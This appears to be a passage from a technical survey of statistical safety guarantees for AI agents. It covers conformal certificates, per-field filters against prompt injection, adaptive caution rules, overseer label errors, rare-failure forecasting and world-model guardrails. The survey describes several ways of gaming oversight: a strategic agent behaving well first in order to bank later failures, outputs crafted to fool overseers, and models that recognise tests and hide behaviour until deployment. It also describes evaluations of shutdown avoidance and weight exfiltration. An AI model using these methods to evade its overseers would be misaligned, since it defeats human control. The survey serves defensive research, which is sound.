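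Mouzouni describes the reliability level as a lower bound on how often the top answer will be right. This is true only on average over calibration samples. Suppose a system's top answer is right 90% of the time. In 43% of samples of 50 questions, at least 46 answers will be right, and the level will be 90.2% or more, above the true rate. An overseer who wants to be confident about a particular sample needs a lower number. For 48 right answers out of 50, the ordinary 95% lower confidence bound is about 88%, six points below the reliability level.

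The certificate also assumes that future questions resemble the checked ones and that software can recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which is much harder for 30-page reports than for numbers. Although the title refers to agents, the experiments used single questions and answers. To certify a travel-booking agent this way, an overseer would have to run each task ten times, presumably in a sandbox, and decide which trajectories count as the same answer.

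### Separate budgets for the parts of a tool call

When an agent pays an invoice, an error in the message to the supplier matters much less than an error in the account number. A single error rate for the whole action does not distinguish between them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate error limit for each kind of field in a tool call, such as destinations (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content.

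Some attacks hide instructions in a web page or email. A violation occurs when these instructions change a field against the user's wishes and the filter lets the change through. If the filter guarantees a violation rate of at most 1% over all fields, the rate for one type of field can still be higher. Destinations made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so if every violation fell on a destination, the rate for destinations could reach 1%/0.12, or about 8%. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, only 2.9% of all fields were violated, but the filter let through every attack on a destination field.

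Their remedy uses *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other bounded losses. Each field gets a score for how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's own request, and the filter allows fields that score below a threshold. For each kind of field, the overseer picks the highest threshold at which

(violations allowed in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

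The extra 1 in the numerator is there because nobody yet knows whether the next field will be a violation, so it is counted as one. With 399 destination fields and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most three violations.

The lowest limit this formula can guarantee is again 1/(n + 1), which matters for rare fields. A 1% limit for credentials requires at least 99 of them, but the calibration sets held no more than 22, compared with 145 to 531 destinations, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with destinations and commands, so the guarantee covers the group but not credentials alone.

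In recorded runs of six language models, the share of attacks that changed any high-risk field fell from 39.7% without a defence to zero with the filter. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 35.1% to 9.9% if the filter rejected suspicious calls, or to 25.2% if it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones where possible. A simpler filter, which also checked each field separately but used a fixed threshold and offered no statistical guarantee, let 2.1% of attacks through and completed 32.3% of tasks with the same kind of replacement. These completion rates are estimates, because the agents could not respond to a blocked call.

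An overseer could also misread the limit, because it applies to all fields of a kind, including those that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85–94% of the destinations. If they targeted only 1% in real use, a filter could satisfy a 1% limit even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues describe an alternative that removes this problem by calibrating only on attacked fields, but it requires enough examples of attacks.

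Attackers can also change their methods after calibration. The limit then loosens from α to α + D, where D is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. With α = 1% and D = 20%, the limit is 21%. An overseer rarely knows D. In one test, attackers stopped leaving the exact account or address in the text that the agent read. The simpler filter's threshold then let through violations in 4.8% of destination fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Calibrating the separate thresholds on the new attacks reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the score had become so uninformative that the filter interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

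When an attacker tried several successful prompts and chose the one hardest to detect, the separate thresholds let none of these attacks through, while the simpler filter let through 3.6–6.5%. But this attacker only chose from a list, as in most fixed tests, and did not train against the filter as KataGo's opponents had trained against KataGo.

### An agent that changes its own policy

Exchangeability can fail without any attacker. When developers train an agent further, its actions change, so records of its old actions no longer represent its new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of shift has an unusual advantage, because developers can compute exactly how much more or less often the new agent will take each action, even though nobody knows how the world will respond to a new action.

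For example, a safe policy might take action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the new policy, after training, takes A 20% of the time and B 80%. If action A breaks a rule 1% of the time and action B 10%, the rate of violations would rise from 1.9% to 8.2%, which is above the 5% the overseer tolerates.

The method limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. It caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1.6, the cap leaves A at 0.2 and cuts B to 0.16. After rescaling, the agent takes A 55.6% of the time and B 44.4%, and the violation rate is 5.0%. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

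In practice, the violation rates of A and B are unknown, so the method estimates them from the safe policy's records. To judge the policy with β = 1.6, it weights each recorded action by how often that policy takes it relative to the safe policy, which is 4.4 for B and 0.6 for A. It also includes the next case in the estimate as though it were certain to be a violation. It raises β from its smallest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance.

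For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if a different case took the place of one calibration case. If that change averaged 2%, a tolerance of 5% would become a bound of 6.9%. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute when an agent has gone through several rounds of training, so the experiments used approximations.

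The other assumptions are that the starting policy is safe enough, that the developers can compute both policies' probabilities, and that the mix of situations stays the same. The last assumption would fail if people gave a more capable agent harder or more dangerous jobs. Prinster and colleagues add that the guarantee is an average over situations, so it provides little information about whether a particular action is safe in a particular situation.

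The tests were quite unlike the work of a language agent with an email account. In one, a very small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of symbols in an artificial version of a protein design problem, and a sequence that broke the problem's rules counted as a violation. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules without control, but control kept the rate near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A violation in this test wastes only one evaluation, but an agent with access to a bank account could do far more harm if its overseer tolerated a 60% violation rate.

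### Adjusting caution after each result

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without exchangeability altogether. They give the system a single dial, λ, and adjust it after every decision. If a higher λ means more caution, the rule is

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target for the average loss, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a success lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 successes to cancel out one failure, which is a failure rate of one in 20.

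The guarantee comes from adding up the adjustments. Over T decisions, the total change in λ is

λ(T) − λ(0) = η × (total loss − αT).

Dividing by ηT and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λ(T) − λ(0)) / (ηT).

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of events, including one an opponent chooses. But it is useful only if λ stays below some limit. If λ keeps rising in proportion to T, the last term never shrinks and the average loss stays above the target.

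Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the system is *eventually safe*. There must be some level of caution, λ_safe, such that if λ stays at or above it for K decisions in a row, the average loss over those decisions is no more than α. Whenever λ has been that high for K decisions, it stops rising. The average loss is then at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ(0))/η + K) / T.

Suppose λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and K is 1. With the numbers above, the bound is 16% after 100 decisions and 6.1% after 1,000.

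For many agents, the most cautious option could be to do nothing and call a person. That satisfies the assumption if doing nothing is harmless, as it is for an agent that drafts emails but not for one halfway through moving a database.

The rule can't prevent a first catastrophe, because λ rises only after a loss has occurred. A company that loses its only copy of a database on the first day is not helped by a low average loss over the following year. The rule also works only if losses are discovered soon enough to adjust the next decisions, and some harms take months to discover.

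One of the paper's simulations shows that a safe average distance does not rule out a collision. A robot had to cross a busy university square among simulated pedestrians who followed the recorded movements of real people, and the rule aimed to keep it an average of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest of four step sizes, the average distance was 3.3 metres, but the robot collided with someone. With the three larger step sizes, it reacted faster and crossed without a collision. It also crossed about a third faster than a robot that used conformal prediction to draw a safety zone around each pedestrian, because it ignored people who were not in its way.

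A strategic agent could exploit the rule by behaving well first. With the same numbers, 1,000 successes lower λ from 0 to −5, and the agent can then fail 64 times in a row before λ reaches the safe level of 1. Its overall failure rate is 64 out of 1,064, or 6.0%, which is within the bound. The overseer can reduce this risk by never letting λ fall below 0. The bound still holds, since this floor only adds caution, and the longest run of failures drops from 64 to 11.

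*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to decide when a system should trust a cheap language model and when to rely on an expensive one. The system is still learning while the threshold adjusts, so an ordinary calibration set would go out of date. The method also recalibrates on fresh cases once training ends. On two question-answering benchmarks, it cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods while still meeting the coverage target.

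The rule can work with overseers less capable than the agent. In experiments in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), weaker overseers kept the actual violation rate close to the chosen target.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these methods depend on someone knowing which answers were right or which actions did harm. An overseer who is less capable than the system will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 outputs and judges 950 of them acceptable, but is wrong about one in ten of those 950. If all 50 rejections are correct, only 855 outputs are acceptable, so the true rate is 85.5% rather than the certified 95%.

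More calibration cases make the estimate of the overseer's judgements more precise but don't correct the mistakes in them. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) states more generally that when labels are noisy, the coverage guarantee holds for the noisy labels and does not automatically extend to the true ones.

Random labeling mistakes are often harmless, or only make the prediction sets larger than necessary. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from one person, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of the images. The target coverage was 90%, but the prediction sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. If a person accidentally labels a picture of a cat "truck", the classifier gives "truck" a low probability, so the case gets a high score. A few such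 scores raise the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger.

The extra caution can make a system much less useful. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses conformal risk control to remove false claims from descriptions of images, and the system abstains if no claim survives. With 15% of the calibration labels flipped at random, the system abstained on 77% of images, up from 25%. The guarantee held, with measured risk falling from 5.4% to less than 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026), which decides when to trust a language model's comparison of two answers, shows the same pattern. With up to 20% random errors in the labels, the error rate stayed below the target of 10%, but many versions of the system accepted almost no comparisons.

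Systematic labelling mistakes can lower coverage. Einbinder and colleagues also simulated labellers who marked rare cases as the most common class, as a doctor might after seeing hundreds of normal scans and a few abnormal ones. Coverage fell with only 5% of the labels wrong. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise finds that bad labels can raise or lower coverage, depending on the kind of error.

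The overseer's 95 mistakes are probably of the dangerous kind. An output that fools the overseer usually looks right, and the system may well have been confident in it too. Such cases enter the calibration set with low scores and lower the threshold, whereas the random error about the truck raised it. With a target of 90%, the overseer could let the system act on its top answer every time without asking for help, because that answer appears right in 95% of cases.

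An overseer who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the threshold that clean labels would have given, if the noise level is known and the mistakes don't depend on the particular input. Einbinder and colleagues describe a correction for any kind of mistake, which in effect subtracts the share of wrong labels from the error target. (Their printed formula adds it, which appears to be a slip.) If 9.5% of the labels are wrong, an overseer with a 10% target has to calibrate at 0.5%, which requires at least 199 cases and would probably produce sets too large to be useful.

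The overseer also has to measure the share of wrong labels, by comparing a sample of judgements with labels from a better source. For a payment, the supplier can confirm a week later whether the money arrived. For a long proof or a security review from a system that outperforms every available expert, the only better source may be another AI system, which could make the same mistakes.

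## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Even with perfect labels, an overseer learns little about very rare failures from a test of practical size. Suppose a developer gives a language model 3,000 independent trials, drawn from the same mix of requests that users will send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is

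p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still produce a million failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure. No test set is nearly that large, so developers have to get more information out of each trial and then extrapolate.

### Elicitation probability

Testing a query once shows only whether the model passed or failed that time. Because a language model samples its words at random, the same query can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows a specified behaviour. Two queries can both pass a single trial even if their elicitation probabilities are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹², so knowing these probabilities gives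 a developer much more information than knowing that both passed.

Models often have a low but non-zero probability of responding harmfully to a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. For each request, they generated one response by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 responses at random. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

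| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who sampled once would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps, in which all logarithms are natural:

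1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Sort the scores. The ith highest gets a survival probability S = i/m, an estimate of the share of all queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = a × score + b, to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
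5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score.

The result is

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

the score that one query in n reaches. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the formula in this form. (The last line of the original derivation has the sign of b reversed.) To turn the score back into a probability, one calculates exp(−exp(−Q)).

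Suppose a test of 1,000 queries puts the 1-in-100 query at p = 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query at p = 10⁻⁴. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by about 0.41 each time n grows tenfold. Two more tenfold steps bring the score to −1.41 for the 1-in-100,000 query, a probability of about 1.7%.

Each tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78, so the last probability is 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. A line fitted to log p itself would have subtracted 2 from the exponent each time, giving a probability of 100% at 1 in 100,000 and more than 100% after that.

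The method is named after the Gumbel distribution. In extreme value theory, this is one of three distributions that the highest of many random draws tends to follow, whatever the draws themselves look like. If the Gumbel applies, log S is close to a straight line far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues argue, by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, that it should apply. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight or that the top ten of a few hundred queries are far enough into it.

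### Forecasts of misuse and power-seeking

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the answer from Claude models released in 2024 or from their base versions. They split the queries into small test sets and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and used each test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment set.

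In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence, because the probability of a fixed text can be computed in a single pass through the model. A model could reveal the same information in other words, so the figures understate the risk of misuse, but they are still a fair test of the extrapolation.

When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With larger tests, the average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude at 100 queries to 1.3 at 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

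Some forecasts were wrong by far more than the average. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors involved small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But the difference between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ may matter a great deal to a developer who expects a billion queries.

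Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%.

A smaller experiment used real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of a fixed sentence, with up to 10,000 queries in deployment. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did. The forecast also exceeded 50% in three out of four of these cases.

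Small chances of failure can also add up over many queries, even if no single query is dangerous. The researchers used 1,000 test queries to forecast this total risk, the chance that at least one query causes a failure. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

To test for power-seeking, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales assistant or legal adviser. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it from being shut down, or move its weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose this option. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

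The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is the case where a developer would most need a forecast. The average errors there were 14 and 18 points. For combined scores over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. An answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence of how an agent with a code shell will behave, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently on open-ended prompts.

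### Why the forecasts usually run high

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the sources of the method's errors and found that it overpredicts on average even if the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the forecast exceeds Q(n) by an average of 2.1 times the amount the score rises when n grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). That rise is 0.18 in the example above, so if the true value for the 1-in-100,000 query were 1.7%, a forecast with the average error would be 5.9%.

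Two features of the fit cause this. First, the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score of the 1-in-1,000 query, but that score's average rarity on the fit's logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed rarity, so the line tilts towards higher scores. Second, the method fits the line to predict rarity from score, then uses it to predict score from rarity. Random scatter in the scores flattens the line, which gives a higher score for the same rarity.

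The actual worst query in a deployment also tends to score above Q(n), but only by about 0.6 units, so the forecast still exceeds the actual worst score by 1.5 units. This excess is 0.8 units for a deployment ten times the size of the test and 2.3 units for one a thousand times the size. Jones and colleagues likewise observed that their forecasts ran slightly high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

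A curved tail adds another error. If very high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, the forecast is even further above the true value. If they become rare more slowly, this error partly cancels the first or makes the forecast too low. Schwarzer and Niekum measured several properties of recorded chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly across properties and test sizes. No fixed correction would therefore work for all of them.

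### Failure types missing from the test

Overprediction is a fairly safe error, but the forecast can be far too low if a whole type of failure is absent from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, and no other query is nearly as likely to succeed. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test has none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and a developer might forecast 1.7% for the worst query when the true figure is 50%.

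Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of Jones and colleagues' work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the method's weakness, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it give no sign of the drop.

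No way of fitting the line can solve this problem, because the missing type doesn't appear in the data. The developer can run a larger test, but by the 3/n rule it would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one that uses the trick. Extrapolation can forecast beyond the size of the test only for failure types that the test already contains.

### Training for predictable failures

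Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model instead of the forecast. A formula computes the forecast from the model's scores, which depend on its weights, so a computer can work out how to adjust the weights to reduce the forecast error.

The main experiment was a password game. A system prompt contained a secret word and an instruction not to reveal it, and other prompts were attempts to extract it. An optimisation program produced about 0.3% of these attempts, which were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong attacks, while a deployment of 891 contained about three.

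In one illustrative run without safeguards, the original forecast for the worst prompt was a 35% chance of a leak, but the true figure was 93%. After training, both figures were about 98%, so the model had become more predictable by leaking more often. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore blocked the training signal from any prompt whose risk it would have increased.

With this restriction, the squared error of the forecast for a 0.6-billion-parameter model fell by a factor of about 60, and the chance of a leak on the worst prompt fell to almost nothing. Training the model directly not to leak prevented leaks equally well, but it improved the forecast less and changed the model's ordinary behaviour over 100 times as much. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4 over three runs, partly because the forecasts for that model were already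 better.

The final test used passwords that were new to the model but the same types of attack as in training. The results therefore show that developers can remove a rare weakness they already have examples of while keeping forecasts accurate. A failure type that nobody has found would be missing from both the training data and the test.

### Cheaper estimates for single queries

All of these forecasts start from elicitation probabilities. If a query's probability is one in 10,000, a developer using plain sampling needs tens of thousands of responses for even a rough estimate.

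Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, then sample from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of them. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is then 100/500 × 1/10,000, or one in 50,000.

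The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights, and it can miss harmful responses that the original model would write but the unsafe version rarely would. A second model decides which responses count as harmful. As Angell and colleagues note, a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that such a judge doesn't recognise.

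Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use an unsafe version, but they blend it with the original by mixing the two models' raw scores for the possible next tokens at each step, with a weight α on the original. The logarithm of the rate at which the blend complies with a harmful request is roughly linear in α. If a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, extending the line gives 0.01% for the original model at α = 1.

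They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that it had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Blending needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling to separate the two groups equally well, and it also beat importance sampling. But the test measured only ranking, so a method that made every estimate ten times too low would have scored just as well. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate, which a forecast requires.

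Rare event analysis borrows methods from statistical physics to study much rarer outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used 8 million generated texts to examine completions with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. These completions were unusual in properties such as readability, and they came from a small model trained on simple stories, so nobody yet knows how well the approach works for safety failures in a large model.

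### Bounds that prove risk but not safety

An estimate can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead compute a lower bound on a query's elicitation probability. A model's possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When it finds a harmful response, it multiplies the probabilities of that response's tokens and adds the product to a running total. However badly the search goes, the total never exceeds the true probability, because it includes only harmful responses that the model can produce.

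In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the search generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. This implies an average of at least 600 harmful responses per billion uses of that prompt. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful responses and gave only an upper bound of 4.9%, with 95% confidence. The experiment counted a response as harmful if it contained one of three listed terms, which could also appear in a warning.

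Despite the paper's title, this bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. To prove that the probability of a harmful response is below one in a million, the search would have to find harmless responses that together make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability. For all but the shortest answers, there are far too many such responses to find. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a related method with the same limitation, since a non-zero result proves that a violation exists but a zero doesn't rule one out.

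### Long agent runs

For a language agent, the counterpart of a query is a whole task. Estimating elicitation probabilities for 1,000 one-hour tasks from 100 runs each would take 100,000 hours of agent time. The shortcut of computing the probability of one fixed text doesn't help, because an agent can reach the same bad result by many different trajectories.

Angell and colleagues tested only single responses, from models that do not reason at length before answering. They sketch an extension to conversations, which multiplies the correction factors from every turn and needs a simulated user to write the replies. Random variation in the factors would compound with each multiplication, so the estimates would probably become very noisy over hundreds of steps.

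Evaluators sometimes split a long, dangerous task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, and record whether it reaches that milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what an evaluator can conclude if every trial fails. They use a published record in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten trials at each of four milestones.

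Forty failures in a row are still possible, with a probability of 2.5%, if the agent has an 8.8% chance of success at every milestone. What this means for deployment depends on what a failed attempt erases:

- If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of about 0.006%. The record then supports a bound of 1% on the chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. A longer computation extends this to 185.
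- If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the same record supports the 1% bound for only 10 attempts.

Many language agents are closer to the second case, because they save files and notes as they work. An overseer who wrongly assumed that every failure erased the agent's progress would overstate the number of safe attempts by a factor of 17 or more.

Even the smaller number depends on the assumption that an agent's chance of success at a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent breaks this assumption if it learns from its failed attempts or reaches a milestone in a better position than the evaluators prepared. The number also depends on the agent having no other route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that evaluators can't use the test to check whether its prepared states match those in deployment.

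### Users who change their requests

Jones and colleagues assume a form of exchangeability, that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Real attackers adapt to the model's answers, which the simulated attackers did not do. In the example of the hidden trick, attackers who learn that it works might raise its share of queries from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The forecast would then be wrong even if the test had included the trick at the right rate.

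Rewording a request can change the risk even when the user isn't trying to. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the paraphrase that raised it most. A developer who tested only the original wording would have called the request safe.

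The researchers then used 30% of these paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. Because they split the paraphrases at random, nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The result shows that a sample of wordings can represent other wordings of the same requests, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

Forecasts for a billion queries also have to allow for retries, since many of the queries may be repeats of the most promising ones. A query with an elicitation probability of 1.7% will probably fail on a single try, but a user who sends it 100 times has an 82% chance of at least one success.

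Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using elicitation probabilities from recent real queries. This would reveal gradual changes in what users ask and let the developer estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. It would be less useful against a trick that spreads among users within hours.

### Models that recognise a test

A more serious problem arises if the model behaves differently in tests. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Under test conditions, its elicitation probability may be practically zero for every query, so even a developer who estimates it perfectly won't learn how the model will behave in 2032. A failure that was too rare to find in tests could become routine once the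 model detects that year.

A larger test does not help here, although it would if the failure type were missing by chance. If the model can recognise every test, the failure is absent from all of them. Using unsafe versions of the model to make estimation more efficient does not help either. Importance sampling corrects the results to match what the original model would do with the same prompt, so if that prompt looks like a test, the corrected estimate is low, which is accurate for that prompt.

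Hilton argues that researchers need to examine a model's internal workings to find such failures, because sampling its outputs is not enough. ARC has started with a much simpler problem, estimating the probability that a model with one to four layers outputs one particular token. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Pernice and Aranguri note that importance sampling performed best in those experiments, so the activation-based methods have not yet outperformed sampling even on this simpler problem.

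Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from recorded real tasks. However, a recording can't contain events that have not happened yet, such as a change of year or the model's first access to a new system. Monitoring during deployment covers those events, but it can only detect a change in behaviour after it has begun.

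## Bounding the probability of harm across world models

If an agent recognises tests, any forecast based on its test behaviour can be worthless. An overseer can avoid this problem by predicting the effects of each proposed action instead of which actions the agent will take. The effects of a bank transfer, for example, don't depend on whether the agent thinks it is being tested. But the overseer then needs a model of everything the agent might affect.

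### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals of this kind, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Each has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

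One of their examples is a service that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification forbids sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. For each order, the verifier must confirm that the risk stays below a set bound. The check on GPT-4o's plans for the wheeled robot had the same three parts on a much smaller scale. Its world model was a set of bounds on the robot's motion, its specification was a ban on touching obstacles, and its verifier was a reachability calculation.

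The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. As with a runtime monitor, nobody has to understand the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The table lists three versions from each ranking.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned black-box simulator | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
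| Specification | Judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider many theories of the world at once, because nobody has a single trustworthy model of everything an agent might affect. They assume that one of the theories is right, but not that anyone knows which. Going with the majority of theories fails if the right one is in the minority. Using the most pessimistic theory's estimate never understates the risk, but a single absurd theory can then block every action. Their method uses the most pessimistic estimate among the theories that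 remain plausible given the evidence.

Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight proportional to its *prior*, the weight it had before any evidence, times the probability it gave to the observations. The guardrail ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and keeps theory n if

wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a cutoff between 0 and 1. It blocks an action if any theory it keeps puts the chance of harm above the overseer's tolerance.

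The main theorem applies if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every action at every time:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory the guardrail keeps.

The proof depends on a limit to how misleading the evidence can be. Because the true theory generated the observations, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never does, its weight always exceeds α. Since the weights sum to 1, the true theory then always passes the test above and stays in the set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true one.

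Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the theorem doesn't require exchangeable observations, so it covers an agent whose own actions change what it sees. But it assumes that the true theory is on the list, that a computer can calculate the weights exactly, and that every theory assigns a probability to a well-defined harm event. The overseer also has to know how small the true theory's prior might be. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a theory can remain on the list with a weight of about one in 20 million.

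### Three theories about a server

Suppose an agent asks to restart a hospital's records server, and harm means an outage that delays someone's treatment. The guardrail has three theories:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: the server will restart normally | 80% | 0.1% |
| B: other equipment depends on the server | 19% | 2% |
| C: the server has a serious fault | 1% | 40% |

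The weighted average is 0.86%, so a guardrail using the average would allow the restart at a tolerance of 1%. Under the cautious rule, the decision depends on the cutoff α. The guardrail always keeps A, keeps B if α is at most about 0.19, and keeps C if α is at most 0.01.

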